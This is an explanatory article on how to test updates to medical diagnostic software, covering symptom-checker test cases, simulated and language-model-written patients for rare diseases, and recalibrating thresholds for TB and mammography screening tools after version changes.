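Turning a report into a test case can also reveal the diagnosis. ITU's draft report *TDD update (TG-Symptom)* (2022) describes a test of a web-based diagnosis tool on 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When a researcher who knew the diagnosis entered three to six key findings from each case, the tool listed the right disease among its 30 suggestions in 48 cases. When the researchers pasted in the whole case history, it did so in 37. The tool may have handled long texts badly, but a person who knows the diagnosis also tends to pick the findings that point to it.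 Someone who doesn't know the diagnosis should therefore extract the findings.

Test cases taken from patient records better represent the people who will use the tool, but the developer has to get permission, remove identifying details and pay clinicians to check the diagnoses. ITU lists several reasons why the records may mislead. Hospitals often choose diagnostic codes for billing, and doctors may not note the absence of symptoms that a symptom checker would ask about. Records also contain information from after the first visit, including the results that settled the diagnosis.

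The developer therefore has to cut each record off at the point where the tool would have been used. Researchers testing Ada DX, a diagnosis tool for doctors, entered the findings from 93 patients with rare inflammatory diseases in the order they had accumulated. According to ITU's final report, the tool ranked the right disease first in 37.6% of cases before the doctors had diagnosed it, and in 89.3% at the time of diagnosis. A test on complete records would give a result close to the higher figure, although patients at the start of an illness can give the tool much less information.

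Medical records leave out people who never saw a doctor or never received a diagnosis, and researchers often exclude more. In a Spanish emergency department, 1,015 patients used a symptom checker called Mediktor, but the researchers counted only 622 of them. They excluded patients who left without a diagnosis, those whose final diagnosis was only a symptom, and those whose disease was not in Mediktor's database. The last exclusion causes a particular problem when an update adds diseases, because more patients then qualify for the new version's test than for the old version's. Testers have to run both versions on the same patients, including those whose disease only one version covers.

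Even large collections of records contain few patients with any given rare disease. ITU describes a study that used the records of 8,363 adults to examine five symptom checkers; 168 of the adults had HIV, hepatitis C or both. A developer would need about a million records from the general population to find 100 patients with a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

### Reports from users

Symptom checkers can ask users some weeks later what their doctor found. This is cheap, and the test cases keep the answers that real patients gave. Nishibayashi and colleagues report that Ubie had 16,715 such cases for its tests on common diseases. Of the 20 rare diseases they considered, however, only eight had both more than 30 reports and a past update to test. The reference diagnosis is also limited to what users remember and choose to report. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of AI agents that interviewed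 13,917 users of the Fitbit app, has the same limitation.

Users who reply differ from those who don't. Someone who died, never saw a doctor or lost faith in the app is unlikely to answer, while someone whose doctor confirmed the app's suggestion may be pleased to report it. Suppose 100 users have lupus, and the incumbent lists it for 60 of them. If 30% of those 60 reply but only 10% of the other 40 do, the developer receives 18 cases that the incumbent got right and four that it got wrong. The incumbent's recall for lupus then appears to be 82%, when it is actually 60%.

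The same replies also distort a comparison between versions. Suppose the candidate misses ten of the 60 patients the incumbent caught and catches ten of the 40 it missed, so its true recall is also 60%. At the same reply rates, the developer will see three of the losses and one of the gains. The candidate will appear to get 16 of the 22 cases right, against 18 for the incumbent. Recall will seem to have fallen by nine percentage points when it hasn't changed. To reduce this bias, the developer can send reminders to or telephone a random selection of users, whatever the app told them.

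### How developers organise their tests

Infermedica, a Polish company, tests the medical database behind its symptom checker much as programmers test code. *Regression testing in validation of medical content* (Kwiecień, 2020) is the company's own account. The database then held over 680 conditions and almost twice as many symptoms. A doctor who adds a condition or symptom writes at least two test cases for it, based on medical literature or experience, and other editors review the cases. The system automatically reruns all the cases at every update, sometimes five to ten times a day, so the developers learn quickly if a new disease has displaced an old one.

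This method is better suited to finding breakages than to measuring accuracy, although Kwiecień calls it the most objective way to measure accuracy in the company's experience. The doctor who writes the entry for a condition also writes its test cases, and the team sees those cases while improving the entry, so a high pass rate partly reflects that work. Two cases can also both pass even though the tool has become much worse for other patients with the same disease.

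Ada Health employees also describe the company's own practice in a letter, Gilbert (2021), *Periodic Manual Algorithm Updates and Generalizability*. The company's doctors revise the app's medical knowledge, and the company periodically releases a locked version, which doesn't learn from users between releases. Locking ensures that patients get the version the company tested. Gilbert reports that the share of cases with the right disease among the top three suggestions rose by 4.8% between 2018 and 2020 in the company's internal tests. The figure covers all conditions together, so accuracy could still have fallen for some of them.

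Gilbert was responding to an outside study that looked for changes in four apps using three eye-disease vignettes that one clinician wrote, entered and judged. He objects that you can't tell much about a whole app from so few cases in one specialty. He also says Ada works users' feedback into its updates when its medical experts think it appropriate. A company that does this needs to set aside some of the feedback for testing before using any of it to improve the tool.

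If test cases leak into training, the model can score well on them without being better at recognising the disease in new patients. Leaks are especially harmful in a comparison, because developers often train the candidate on more recent data than the incumbent. If those data include the test cases, the candidate gains an advantage that can hide a regression. The developer should keep all of a patient's visits on the same side of the split between training and testing, and search for near-copies of the same case. Public cases are harder to protect because any developer could use them to tune a model. Taylor and Nishibayashi, who both work at Ubie, tested Ubie's checker on 400 such vignettes.

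Companies were unwilling to hand over their software, so the ITU group's benchmark would have had to send test cases to the companies' own servers. The group decided to treat each case as public once it had been sent to any company, so the benchmark would need a constant supply of new ones. The group's closing slides, ITU's *Topic group "Symptom Assessment"* (2023), add that companies could specify the test but must not run it. Inside a company, a team that doesn't build the model can hold the test cases and run the comparison.

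The group had 22 member companies, each with its own benchmark, but their systems could not read one another's cases. The group tried translating cases into SNOMED, a standard medical vocabulary. One simple demonstration program put the right disease first in 79% of cases in the original format but only 56% after translation, because its translation of details such as the type of pain was incomplete. A developer who changes how a tool records symptoms can cause the same kind of drop in accuracy and mistake it for a loss of medical knowledge. The group closed in 2023 without having benchmarked any product on the market.

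### Must-pass cases and random samples

A test set needs two separate parts. The first contains must-pass cases, such as ten textbook presentations of meningitis, and failing any one of them blocks an update's release. Patients from past complaints and cases that an earlier version got wrong also belong in this part. The second is a random sample of the patients who will use the tool, or of those with a particular disease, used to estimate how often the tool is right.

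Passing the must-pass cases is a poor guide to a tool's sensitivity across all patients with a condition, because the cases are not a random sample and the developers have usually worked on the tool until it passed them. Suppose a quarter of patients with meningitis have textbook symptoms, and both the current version and the candidate recognise the disease in 98% of them. Among the other patients with meningitis, the current version recognises it in 70% and the candidate in 50%. The candidate may well pass all ten textbook cases, even though sensitivity to meningitis has fallen from 77% to 62%.

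A random sample can miss a known dangerous fault. If the fault affects one patient in 500, a random sample of 500 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody affected by it. A test case written for that fault, which every update must pass, would catch it if it returned.

A random sample of all users contains many cases of colds and few of rare diseases, so the developer can draw a separate random sample for each disease. Pooling these samples would give rare diseases too much weight in an estimate of overall accuracy. ITU suggests weighting each case by how common its disease is, divided by the number of cases of that disease in the set. If a disease causes 2% of visits and has 20 cases in the set, each case counts for 0.1% of the total. ITU recommends reporting results with and without these weights, since a serious loss of accuracy on a rare disease barely changes the weighted score.

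Vignettes can't replace a random sample of patients, however many the developer collects, because their writers didn't choose the cases at random. For some rare diseases, though, vignettes are all the developer has. If the software gets 18 of 20 vignettes right before an update and 12 after it, the developer has good reason to investigate, but the fall doesn't mean that 30% of real patients with the disease will lose a correct suggestion.

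## Simulated patients for rare diseases

Pankow (2025) had only six patients with Fabry disease on whom to compare Ada Health's symptom checker before and after a change meant to improve its recognition of the disease. The new version ranked Fabry disease first for two of them and the old version for one. A difference of one patient is almost no evidence that the change helped. When real patients are this scarce, developers can use synthetic vignettes, which are cases that a program generates from a database of diseases and their symptoms. Nishibayashi and colleagues used generated patients to predict how each of eight past updates to Ubie's symptom checker had changed the checker's performance on one disease, then compared the predictions with results on real users' reports.

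### Symptoms and their frequencies

The Ubie team took its data from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of abnormalities patients can have, such as joint swelling and glaucoma. HPO's maintainers also list which abnormalities occur in which diseases, and *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2021* reports that they have done this for nearly 8,000 rare diseases. The diseases come mainly from two catalogues, Orphanet for rare diseases and OMIM for genetic ones.

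An entry can also state how often the abnormality occurs among patients with the disease. According to the Human Phenotype Ontology's *Frequency annotations*, the frequency can be a count (such as 7 of 13 patients), a percentage or one of six bands: obligate (100%), very frequent (80–99%), frequent (30–79%), occasional (5–29%), very rare (1–4%) and excluded (0%). Many entries have no frequency; *The Human Phenotype Ontology project* reports that only 46,149 of 110,301 had one in 2013.

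Orphanet's symptom frequencies come from expert consensus and can be very inaccurate. Monarch Initiative's *Frequency Qualifier Evidence Guidelines* gives the example of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. Orphanet lists a spontaneously collapsed lung as very frequent in people with the syndrome, but a study found it in 5–11%. A program using Orphanet's figure would give about 90 of 100 simulated Marfan patients a collapsed lung. Testing on those patients would overstate the benefit of any update that gave the symptom more weight.

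### Generating a patient

A symptom checker has its own vocabulary, so someone first has to translate the HPO terms into it. A software engineer at Ubie did this and a physician reviewed the result, which took about two hours per disease. Purpura became one symptom, bleeding under the skin, while acroparesthesia, an abnormal sensation in the hands and feet, became 11, including finger pain, toe numbness and a burning feeling. The developer has to extend the translation whenever an update adds symptoms, or the simulated patients will have no answers to the new questions.

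To generate a patient with a given disease, Ubie's program does the following:

1. It starts with an empty list of answers.
2. For each abnormality in the disease's HPO entry, it draws a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below the abnormality's frequency, it adds all the matching symptoms from the checker's vocabulary to the list as "present".
4. It draws the patient's age, sex and similar details from a distribution for that disease. HPO's lists don't include these details, so the team compiled them from Orphanet and other sources.
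5. It saves the patient, with the disease as the reference diagnosis.

The table shows an example of this for Blau syndrome, an inherited inflammatory disease, using six of its HPO entries. Each band has to become a single number, so the table uses the midpoint. The random draws are invented.

| Abnormality | Band | Frequency used | Random draw | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial palsy | Occasional | 0.17 | 0.62 | No |
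| Dry mouth | Occasional | 0.17 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Glaucoma | Frequent | 0.55 | 0.71 | No |
| Permanently bent finger | Frequent | 0.55 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Joint swelling | Very frequent | 0.90 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Reddened skin | Very frequent | 0.90 | 0.93 | No |

If the program also draws an age of five and female sex, the simulated patient is a girl with swollen joints, a bent finger and a dry mouth, but without the reddened skin that most patients have.

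The published algorithm records only the symptoms that are present, so the developer has to decide whether the girl answers "absent" or "unknown" when the checker asks about reddened skin. "Absent" counts as evidence against Blau syndrome, while "unknown" may not.

### The simulated interview

Another program plays the patient. It gives the incumbent the girl's age, sex and main complaint, such as swollen joints, and then answers each question from her list. When the interview ends, it records whether Blau syndrome is among the eight suggestions. It then repeats the interview with the candidate, which may ask different questions. The method can therefore catch an update that lowers accuracy for a disease by changing the course of the interview, which a test on a fixed set of answers could miss.

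The estimated effect of the update on disease *d* is

Δ*M*(*d*) = *M*(candidate, *D*, *d*) − *M*(incumbent, *D*, *d*),

where *D* is the set of test cases and *M* is either top-8 recall or top-8 precision. If the incumbent lists Blau syndrome for 62 of 100 simulated patients and the candidate for 45, the estimated change in recall is 0.45 − 0.62 = −0.17, a fall of 17 percentage points. Calculating precision also requires patients with other diseases, for which Ubie used its 16,715 reports from users with common ones.

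### Predicted and measured changes

The Ubie team generated 100 simulated patients for each of the eight diseases. It measured each update's actual effect by rerunning the old and new versions on more than 30 user reports per disease. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Disease | Recall, predicted | Recall, measured (95% interval) | Precision, predicted | Precision, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
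| Lupus | −25.8 | −37.3 (−64.2 to −10.4) | −24.5 | −2.9 |
| Neuromyelitis optica | −20.2 | −39.7 (−70.8 to −8.6) | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| Myasthenia gravis | −7.0 | −11.8 (−24.2 to +0.6) | +0.6 | +4.2 |
| Behçet's disease | 0.0 | +4.7 (−6.4 to +15.8) | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Scleroderma | +33.0 | +14.7 (−0.6 to +30.0) | +30.4 | +7.5 |
| Multiple sclerosis* | −6.0 | +19.1 (+6.2 to +32.0) | −7.5 | −0.3 |
| Crohn's disease* | +31.9 | +1.7 (−12.0 to +15.4) | +6.9 | −0.3 |
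| Parkinson's disease* | +56.1 | +46.1 (+37.3 to +54.9) | +4.5 | −12.6 |

*No frequency data; Ubie assumed 50% for every symptom.

Nishibayashi and colleagues judged the predictions by R-squared, the share of the variation in the measured changes that a straight-line relationship with the predictions accounts for. They considered a value of at least 0.7 useful to developers. For the five diseases with frequency data, R-squared was 0.83 for recall and 0.78 for precision. For all eight diseases, it was 0.69 for recall and 0.16 for precision. They concluded that the method accurately estimates the effect of an update when frequency data exist.

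The best evidence for that conclusion is that the simulation predicted both of the clear losses, in lupus and in neuromyelitis optica, a disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. The interval around each prediction excluded zero. A developer who had run this test before release would have had good reason to pause the release and investigate.

However, the R-squared of 0.83 is based on only five points, and by a standard approximation its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.99. The measured changes are also uncertain, and the intervals for three of the five diseases include zero. The R-squared of 0.69 for all eight diseases depends heavily on Parkinson's disease and falls to 0.49 without it.

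A high R-squared also doesn't mean that the predictions equal the measured changes, only that the two lie near some straight line. For recall on the five diseases, that line is roughly

measured change = 0.96 × predicted change − 10 points.

A prediction of no change therefore corresponds to a ten-point loss on the line, but Behçet's, the only disease with that prediction, did slightly better after its update. Predictions differed from the measured change in recall by an average of 12 points for the five diseases and 22 points for the other three.

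The slope for precision is only 0.19, so the measured changes were about a fifth of the predicted ones. The fit depends on lupus and scleroderma, and the other three diseases show no relationship between predicted and measured changes. The published intervals for precision also look doubtful, because in seven of the eight rows the predicted and measured changes have intervals of exactly the same width, which would be unlikely for two different sets of cases.

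### Damage to diseases the update was not meant to change

Ubie made each of the eight updates for the disease in its row, which the paper calls the target disease. The study therefore tested whether simulation can predict an update's effect on its target disease, which the developers would probably have checked anyway. It reports no results on whether the updates reduced accuracy for other diseases. Such a loss is more worrying because nobody has those diseases in mind, as when developers add Still's disease and the software gets worse at recognizing lupus.

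Running each of the eight updates on the same simulated patients for the seven diseases it was not aimed at would have given 56 more predictions. The team says its common-disease cases can be used to check whether a change for a rare disease makes the software less accurate on common ones, but it doesn't report whether any of the updates did.

Some targeted updates also made the software worse at detecting the disease they targeted. The lupus and neuromyelitis optica updates each lowered recall for their target disease by more than 33 percentage points, with no compensating gain in precision. The study doesn't explain why.

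All eight diseases had enough user reports to measure a change, so none is among the rarest a symptom checker might cover. The method would be most useful for diseases with no reports, but its accuracy for those is unknown. The measured changes may also be biased, because the reports come only from users who replied.

### Why simulated patients differ from real ones

The program draws each abnormality independently, but real symptoms often occur together. Nishibayashi and colleagues give the example of kidney failure, which makes swelling from retained fluid more likely. Suppose half of the patients with a disease have both of two symptoms and the other half have neither. The program will give both symptoms to only a quarter of its simulated patients and just one symptom to half of them, though no real patient has just one. If a checker recognises the disease only when both symptoms are present,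 its recall will be 25% on the simulated patients, compared with 50% on real ones.

Translating into the checker's vocabulary causes the opposite error. When the program draws hyperthyroidism, it gives the simulated patient all six matching symptoms, including weight loss, a fast heartbeat and a fine tremor of the fingers. If each symptom occurred in 60% of patients with hyperthyroidism, independently of the others, fewer than 5% would have all six. Giving each symptom its own probability would be more realistic, but the team expects this to more than double the mapping work.

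If a developer sets every missing symptom frequency to 50%, a hallmark of the disease appears as often as a rare complication. Monarch Initiative's *Frequencies and HPO Annotations* describes software that treats a missing frequency as 100%, which would give every simulated patient the same symptoms. All three diseases without frequencies came from OMIM, and the five with frequencies came from Orphanet. If one catalogue lacks frequencies for a disease, a developer should look in the other or in published patient series, or ask a specialist for estimates, before testing the software on that disease.

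The large errors in precision arose instead because each rare disease made up about 0.5% of Ubie's simulated test set, far more than among real users. Suppose an update reduces recall from 60% to 35%, and both versions wrongly suggest the disease for 167 of the 16,715 other patients. With 100 simulated patients who have the disease, precision falls from 60/227 to 35/202, or by nine points. If the disease were ten times rarer, precision would fall by only 1.4 points. The team says that a realistic mix would require a huge number of cases, but a developer can get the same result by giving each simulated patient with the disease a smaller weight.

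Precision rises if recall grows by a larger factor than the rate of false suggestions, however common the disease is. Weighting therefore can't correct a prediction in the wrong direction, such as the one for Parkinson's disease. That error may come from the assumed frequencies of 50%, or from chance, because the interval around the measured fall just includes zero.

Simulated patients also report their symptoms too completely and precisely. HPO terms describe what doctors find, but a real patient may not notice jaundice or know that she has glaucoma. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them vaguely and mention problems unrelated to the disease.

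Researchers who simulate patients for genetic diagnosis have tried to imitate this. *A new method to measure the semantic similarity from query phenotypic abnormalities* (2018) used the same random draws as Ubie, and in some of its test sets replaced precise terms with vaguer ones and added unrelated symptoms. In *Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions* (2023), Alsentzer, Finlayson and colleagues simulated 42,680 patients across 2,134 diseases. Their program removed each abnormality with 70% probability, made others vaguer with 15% probability, and added common complaints from insurance records.

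These alterations made the patients harder to diagnose. In a test of one program that ranks possible causal genes, each type of alteration lowered the correct gene's average rank, and unrelated symptoms lowered it the most. The programs that Alsentzer and colleagues tested performed about as well on simulated patients as on real ones, except in the easiest category, where both the disease and its gene were already known. That category is the closest to a symptom checker's task, so the alterations don't guarantee realistic results there. A developer can still run the comparison with and without the alterations to see whether a predicted loss of accuracy depends on patients reporting everything perfectly.

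### Patients written by language models

A language model can write a simulated case of Fabry disease in seconds, without a database or a translation. A set of these cases can be a poor sample of real patients, even though each may look convincing.

The clearest evidence comes from psychiatry. *The Average Patient* (2026) asked 17 language models to fill in symptom questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times more. On a depression questionnaire, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of responses, while 47–62% of real people with the same scores did. Larger models, reasoning and different instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

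This lack of variety could hide a regression, as it can in textbook vignettes. The effect may be larger or smaller in interviews about rare physical diseases, since this result comes from questionnaires about depression, a common condition. For somatic complaints, the models also left out some symptoms, presumably because they are less typical. The simulated patients reported fainting in 21% of cases, compared with 76% for real people with the same scores.

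Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, collected 28,800 depression questionnaires from four models. Of the patients with elevated scores, 97.3% satisfied a basic diagnostic rule, which made them plausible individually. But 18.2% of the simulated people reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

Simulated patients can also have the wrong mix of ages, sexes and ethnicities. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models write 36,000 vignettes of US patients with 18 conditions. The proportion of women was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10 of the conditions for one model and 12 for the other. The models overrepresented the sex each disease affects more often, so a set of lupus patients written this way would probably include too few men to reveal a loss of accuracy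 for men. Ubie's method avoids this by drawing age and sex from a stated distribution, which a doctor can check.

Written cases can also reveal the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that the text of a case made diagnosis markedly easier than the structured information available when the patient first arrived. Removing the name of the disease did not eliminate this advantage. Giving the simulator the diagnosis had a much smaller effect, making the simulated laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing.

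Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people to identify possible conditions in written medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. They then repeated the experiment with language models playing the users. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, while people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. Across scenarios, the simulated users' results also showed no relationship to people's results. The chatbots date from 2024, but the finding may still apply to newer ones because it concerns how people describe symptoms and use advice, which a better chatbot doesn't necessarily change.

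A more promising approach is to choose the patient's symptoms without a language model and use the model only to word them. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025), a rule-based expert system generates the findings and a language model turns them into a conversation. This avoids testing a model on what a language model has already learned about the disease. *The Average Patient* found that giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

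The wording of simulated patients' replies still needs checking. In *VeriSim* (2026), a system that adds communication problems to simulated patients, reviewers check whether a patient mentioned a symptom that wasn't in the case, made a medically impossible claim or revealed the diagnosis. Making a patient deliberately vaguer can improve its replies. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three doctors compared replies in 41 conversations and preferred the vaguer patient's in 46.3% of conversations and the original patient's in 24.4%, though some of the vaguer patients still suggested their own diagnoses.

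The language model adds nothing to Ubie's lookup when the checker accepts only "present", "absent" or "unknown". It becomes useful when the checker accepts patients' own typed or spoken words.

Where there are enough real patient records, they can supply the symptoms for simulated patients. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, grouped 50,000 German triage assessments by similarity and built one typical case for each of 514 groups, which a language model then put into words. Each case is weighted by the number of patients it represents. The method dropped groups of fewer than 30 patients unless every patient in the group was an emergency, and 20 of the 121 recorded symptoms appear in none of the cases. The method is therefore better suited to testing triage of common complaints than recognition of rare diseases.

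Developers also use generated patients for training. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a model trained partly on cases that a language model wrote from Orphanet and HPO data. Testing with synthetic vignettes from the same databases would favour such a model over an existing one trained only on real patients, because the new model has already learned the databases' symptom frequencies, including their errors.

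### What to do with a simulated result

A simulated loss is a reason to investigate an update rather than reject it outright. For multiple sclerosis, the simulation predicted that recall would fall by six points, but measured recall rose by 19. A developer who rejected every update with a simulated loss of five points or more would have blocked that improvement.

The developer can start with the simulated patients whose disease the incumbent recognised and the candidate missed. If most of them lack the same symptom, or if the candidate no longer asks a particular question, that is a likely cause to check. The developer can also repeat the simulation with the lowest and then the highest frequency in each band to see whether the loss depends on the frequencies assumed. If the loss persists, a specialist can judge whether the affected patients are realistic and write a few vignettes like them,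 and the developer can look for real patients who match.

Passing a simulated test does not justify releasing an update. With a tolerance of ten points, the update for myasthenia gravis would have passed because its predicted loss was seven points, but the measured loss was nearly 12. Simulation also can't show whether users misunderstand a reworded question, because the simulated patient looks up the right answer whatever the wording. Generating 10,000 patients instead of 100 would narrow the interval around simulated recall to about one point either side, but would not reduce the average error of 12 points that Ubie found even with frequency data. A developer can measure this error for its own tool by replaying past updates on diseases for which it has enough reports, including diseases the updates were not meant to affect.

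## Resetting the decision threshold for a new version

An updated model can rank patients better than the old one and still perform worse in a clinic if its scores run higher or lower and the clinic keeps the old version's threshold. The best evidence comes from tuberculosis (TB) screening, in which software scores chest X-rays for signs of TB and everyone above the threshold gets a sputum test. These products change quickly. According to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), by the time the World Health Organization approved six products in June 2025, developers had released new versions of all three behind its 2021 recommendation.

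### Ranking, calibration and the operating point

Each threshold gives one sensitivity and one specificity, a pair called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the same measure as the AUROC used above for risk models. It is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

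The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a new version gives every patient the square root of the current version's score, so that 0.09 becomes 0.30 and 0.25 becomes 0.50. The order stays the same, so the ROC curve and the AUC do too. But a clinic that keeps its threshold of 0.25 now flags everyone whose old score was above 0.0625. If the clinic raises the threshold to 0.50, it flags exactly the same patients as before.

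Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk have the disease. In the square-root example, at most one of the two versions can be well calibrated, even though they rank patients identically. This matters when clinicians read the number itself as a risk. A developer can often correct it by fitting

logit(*p*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*s*)

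on cases with known diagnoses, where *s* is the model's score, *p* is the corrected risk and logit(*x*) is log(*x*/(1 − *x*)). As long as *b* is positive, the correction leaves the AUC unchanged.

TB scores are not probabilities, and TB researchers use "calibration" to mean choosing a threshold for a local programme. The same score can mean very different things in different products. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a South African comparison of 12 products in which a threshold of 0.5 gave sensitivities from below 50% to 89.1%.

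### An update in Viet Nam

*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compares versions 3.1 and 3.9 of a Korean company's software on X-rays of 2,708 people from Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for TB. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78. The scores also rose, and the median among people without TB went from 0.29 to 0.57. The old version's threshold was 0.217. The figures in the table are calculated from the published counts.

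| | Old version at 0.217 | New version at 0.217 | New version at 0.480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with TB flagged (of 280) | 253 | 270 | 253 |
| People without TB flagged (of 2,428) | 1,315 | 1,868 | 1,380 |
| Sputum tests needed | 1,568 | 2,138 | 1,633 |
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 45.8% | 23.1% | 43.2% |
| Precision | 16.1% | 12.6% | 15.5% |

At the old threshold, the new version needs 570 more tests (36.4%) and finds 17 more people with TB. That is about 34 tests for each extra case, compared with about six per case before the update. A programme with plenty of tests might accept this, but a laboratory already working at capacity could not. A release test that measured only sensitivity would have passed the update as an improvement.

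Raising the threshold to 0.480 restores the old sensitivity and most of the old specificity. The new version then needs 65 more tests than the old one to find the same number of cases, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.148). The higher AUC therefore brought no measurable benefit at the threshold a programme would use. Most of the gain in AUC was at sensitivities between 25% and 75%, which are too low for screening.

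The researchers chose the 0.480 threshold and reported its performance on the same people, so a programme should expect a looser match on new patients. Most of the 2,708 people had been sent for testing because a radiologist found their X-ray abnormal. The 36.4% figure doesn't apply to everyone a programme screens, since most of those people have normal X-rays.

The effect of the update also depends on the clinic's current threshold. At the software's default of 0.50, sensitivity rises from 73.6% to 89.6%. A developer who tested only the default would see this gain and might not think to check clinics that use a lower threshold. The release test has to cover the thresholds customers use.

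Codlin and colleagues also divided the patients into eight groups by sex, age and past TB. Among men aged 55 and over with past TB, 62 of whom had the disease again, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.72. The largest fall was among women under 55 with past TB, from 0.90 to 0.81. But only three of the 54 women in that group had TB, which gives 3 × 51 = 153 pairs of one woman with TB and one without. A fall of 0.09 is about 14 pairs, so it could have come from a single woman with TB ranking below 14 more of the women without it. The 95% interval for the new version runs from 0.51, close to guessing, to 1.00. These data can't show whether the update made the software less accurate for younger women with past TB. To find out, a developer would need more cases or a way to pool evidence across groups.

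### The same update can need different thresholds

Scores can also fall, which is more dangerous because the clinic then misses patients. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three versions of a Dutch TB product on X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa. The AUC barely changed between versions 6 and 7, but the median score fell from 35 to 11 on a scale of 0 to 100. At a threshold of 40, version 6 missed 11 of the 99 people with confirmed TB and version 7 missed 33. The share of people sent for a sputum test fell from 45.9% to 10.3%, and a programme manager might have welcomed the saving without realising that more patients were being missed.

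An earlier study, *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), tested the same CAD4TB update and an update to qXR, an Indian product, on 12,890 X-rays from Bangladesh. Both new versions ranked patients much better. The CAD4TB threshold for 90% sensitivity moved from 62 to 50, while the one for qXR barely moved, even though the median qXR score among people without TB fell from 28.8 to 12. A developer therefore can't use the shift in the average score to decide how far to move the threshold, which depends on the patients who score near it.

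Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues later tested the CAD4TB update on 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho (*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, 2025).

| Update and study | Setting | AUC | Sensitivity aimed for | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB 6 → 7, Qin and colleagues | Bangladesh | 0.82 → 0.90 | 90% | 62 → 50 |
| CAD4TB 6 → 7, Nzimande and colleagues | South Africa and Lesotho | 0.83 → 0.87 | 90% | 52 → 21 |
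| CAD4TB 6 → 7, Fehr and colleagues | Rural South Africa | 0.79 → 0.80 | About 80% | 47 → 20 |
| qXR 2 → 3, Qin and colleagues | Bangladesh | 0.87 → 0.91 | 90% | 61 → 60 |

A programme can't safely borrow a new threshold from a study done elsewhere. If the South African programme had adopted the Bangladeshi figure of 50 for version 7, it would have missed at least a third of its cases, because it already missed a third at 40. A difference in patients could explain this, since everyone in the Bangladeshi study had symptoms, while the South African programme screened local residents whether or not they felt ill.

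A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the scale stable between versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The share of examinations with the top score barely changed, from 10.1% to 10.7%. Under version 2.1, that group included 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642 under version 1.7.

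An update can change which patients the tool flags even when the scale stays stable. Of 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings, 90 had the top score with the old version and 89 with the new one, but 24 had dropped out of the top group and 23 others had entered it. Among cancers found at screening, another 11 dropped out. After the update, a clinic that gives extra attention only to examinations with the top score would no longer give it to the 35 cases that dropped out.

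### Choosing the new threshold and testing it

The developer and the clinic first have to agree what the new threshold should achieve, because a version that ranks patients better can be used either to cut false alarms or to find more cases. In the study by Nzimande and colleagues, the new version raised specificity from 55% to 65% with sensitivity held at 90%, which meant about 620 fewer false alarms among the 6,236 people without TB. With specificity held at 70% instead, it raised sensitivity from 83% to 88%, which meant finding about 14 more of the 288 cases. A programme short of tests would prefer to cut false alarms, while one with tests to spare would prefer to find more cases.

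The developer can then proceed as follows:

1. Set aside two groups of patients with known diagnoses, neither of which contributed to training the candidate.
2. Run the candidate on the first group and choose the threshold that meets the target. With 140 cases and a target of 90% sensitivity, the tool may miss 14, so the threshold goes just below the 15th-lowest score among them.
3. Freeze the model and the threshold together, and treat the pair as the candidate.
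4. Run the incumbent at its current threshold and the candidate at its new one on the second group. Compare sensitivity and specificity with the tolerances, using a paired test because both versions see the same patients.
5. Repeat the comparison for each site or type of scanner that has enough cases.

If the candidate fails the fourth step and the developer adjusts the threshold to fit, the second group is no longer an independent test.

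Patients whose scans helped train an update can easily end up in the group used to test it. Lozan, Musholt and colleagues (2026), in *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, report that software for grading thyroid nodules agreed with an experienced surgeon on 73% of nodules before an update and 93% after it. But the manufacturer had trained the update partly on scans from that hospital, together with the surgeon's gradings, and most of the nodules behind the 93% came from the original patients. Among the most recent patients, the software agreed with the surgeon on 32 of 33 nodules. That is encouraging, but the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 99%.

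The cases used to choose a threshold should also include patients with low scores. In the study by Fehr and colleagues, a version 5 X-ray score above 25 was one of the reasons to ask for sputum. People who had TB without symptoms and scored low on version 5 were therefore less likely to be tested and counted. This makes version 5 look more sensitive than it is and leaves out any such patients whom a later version would have caught.

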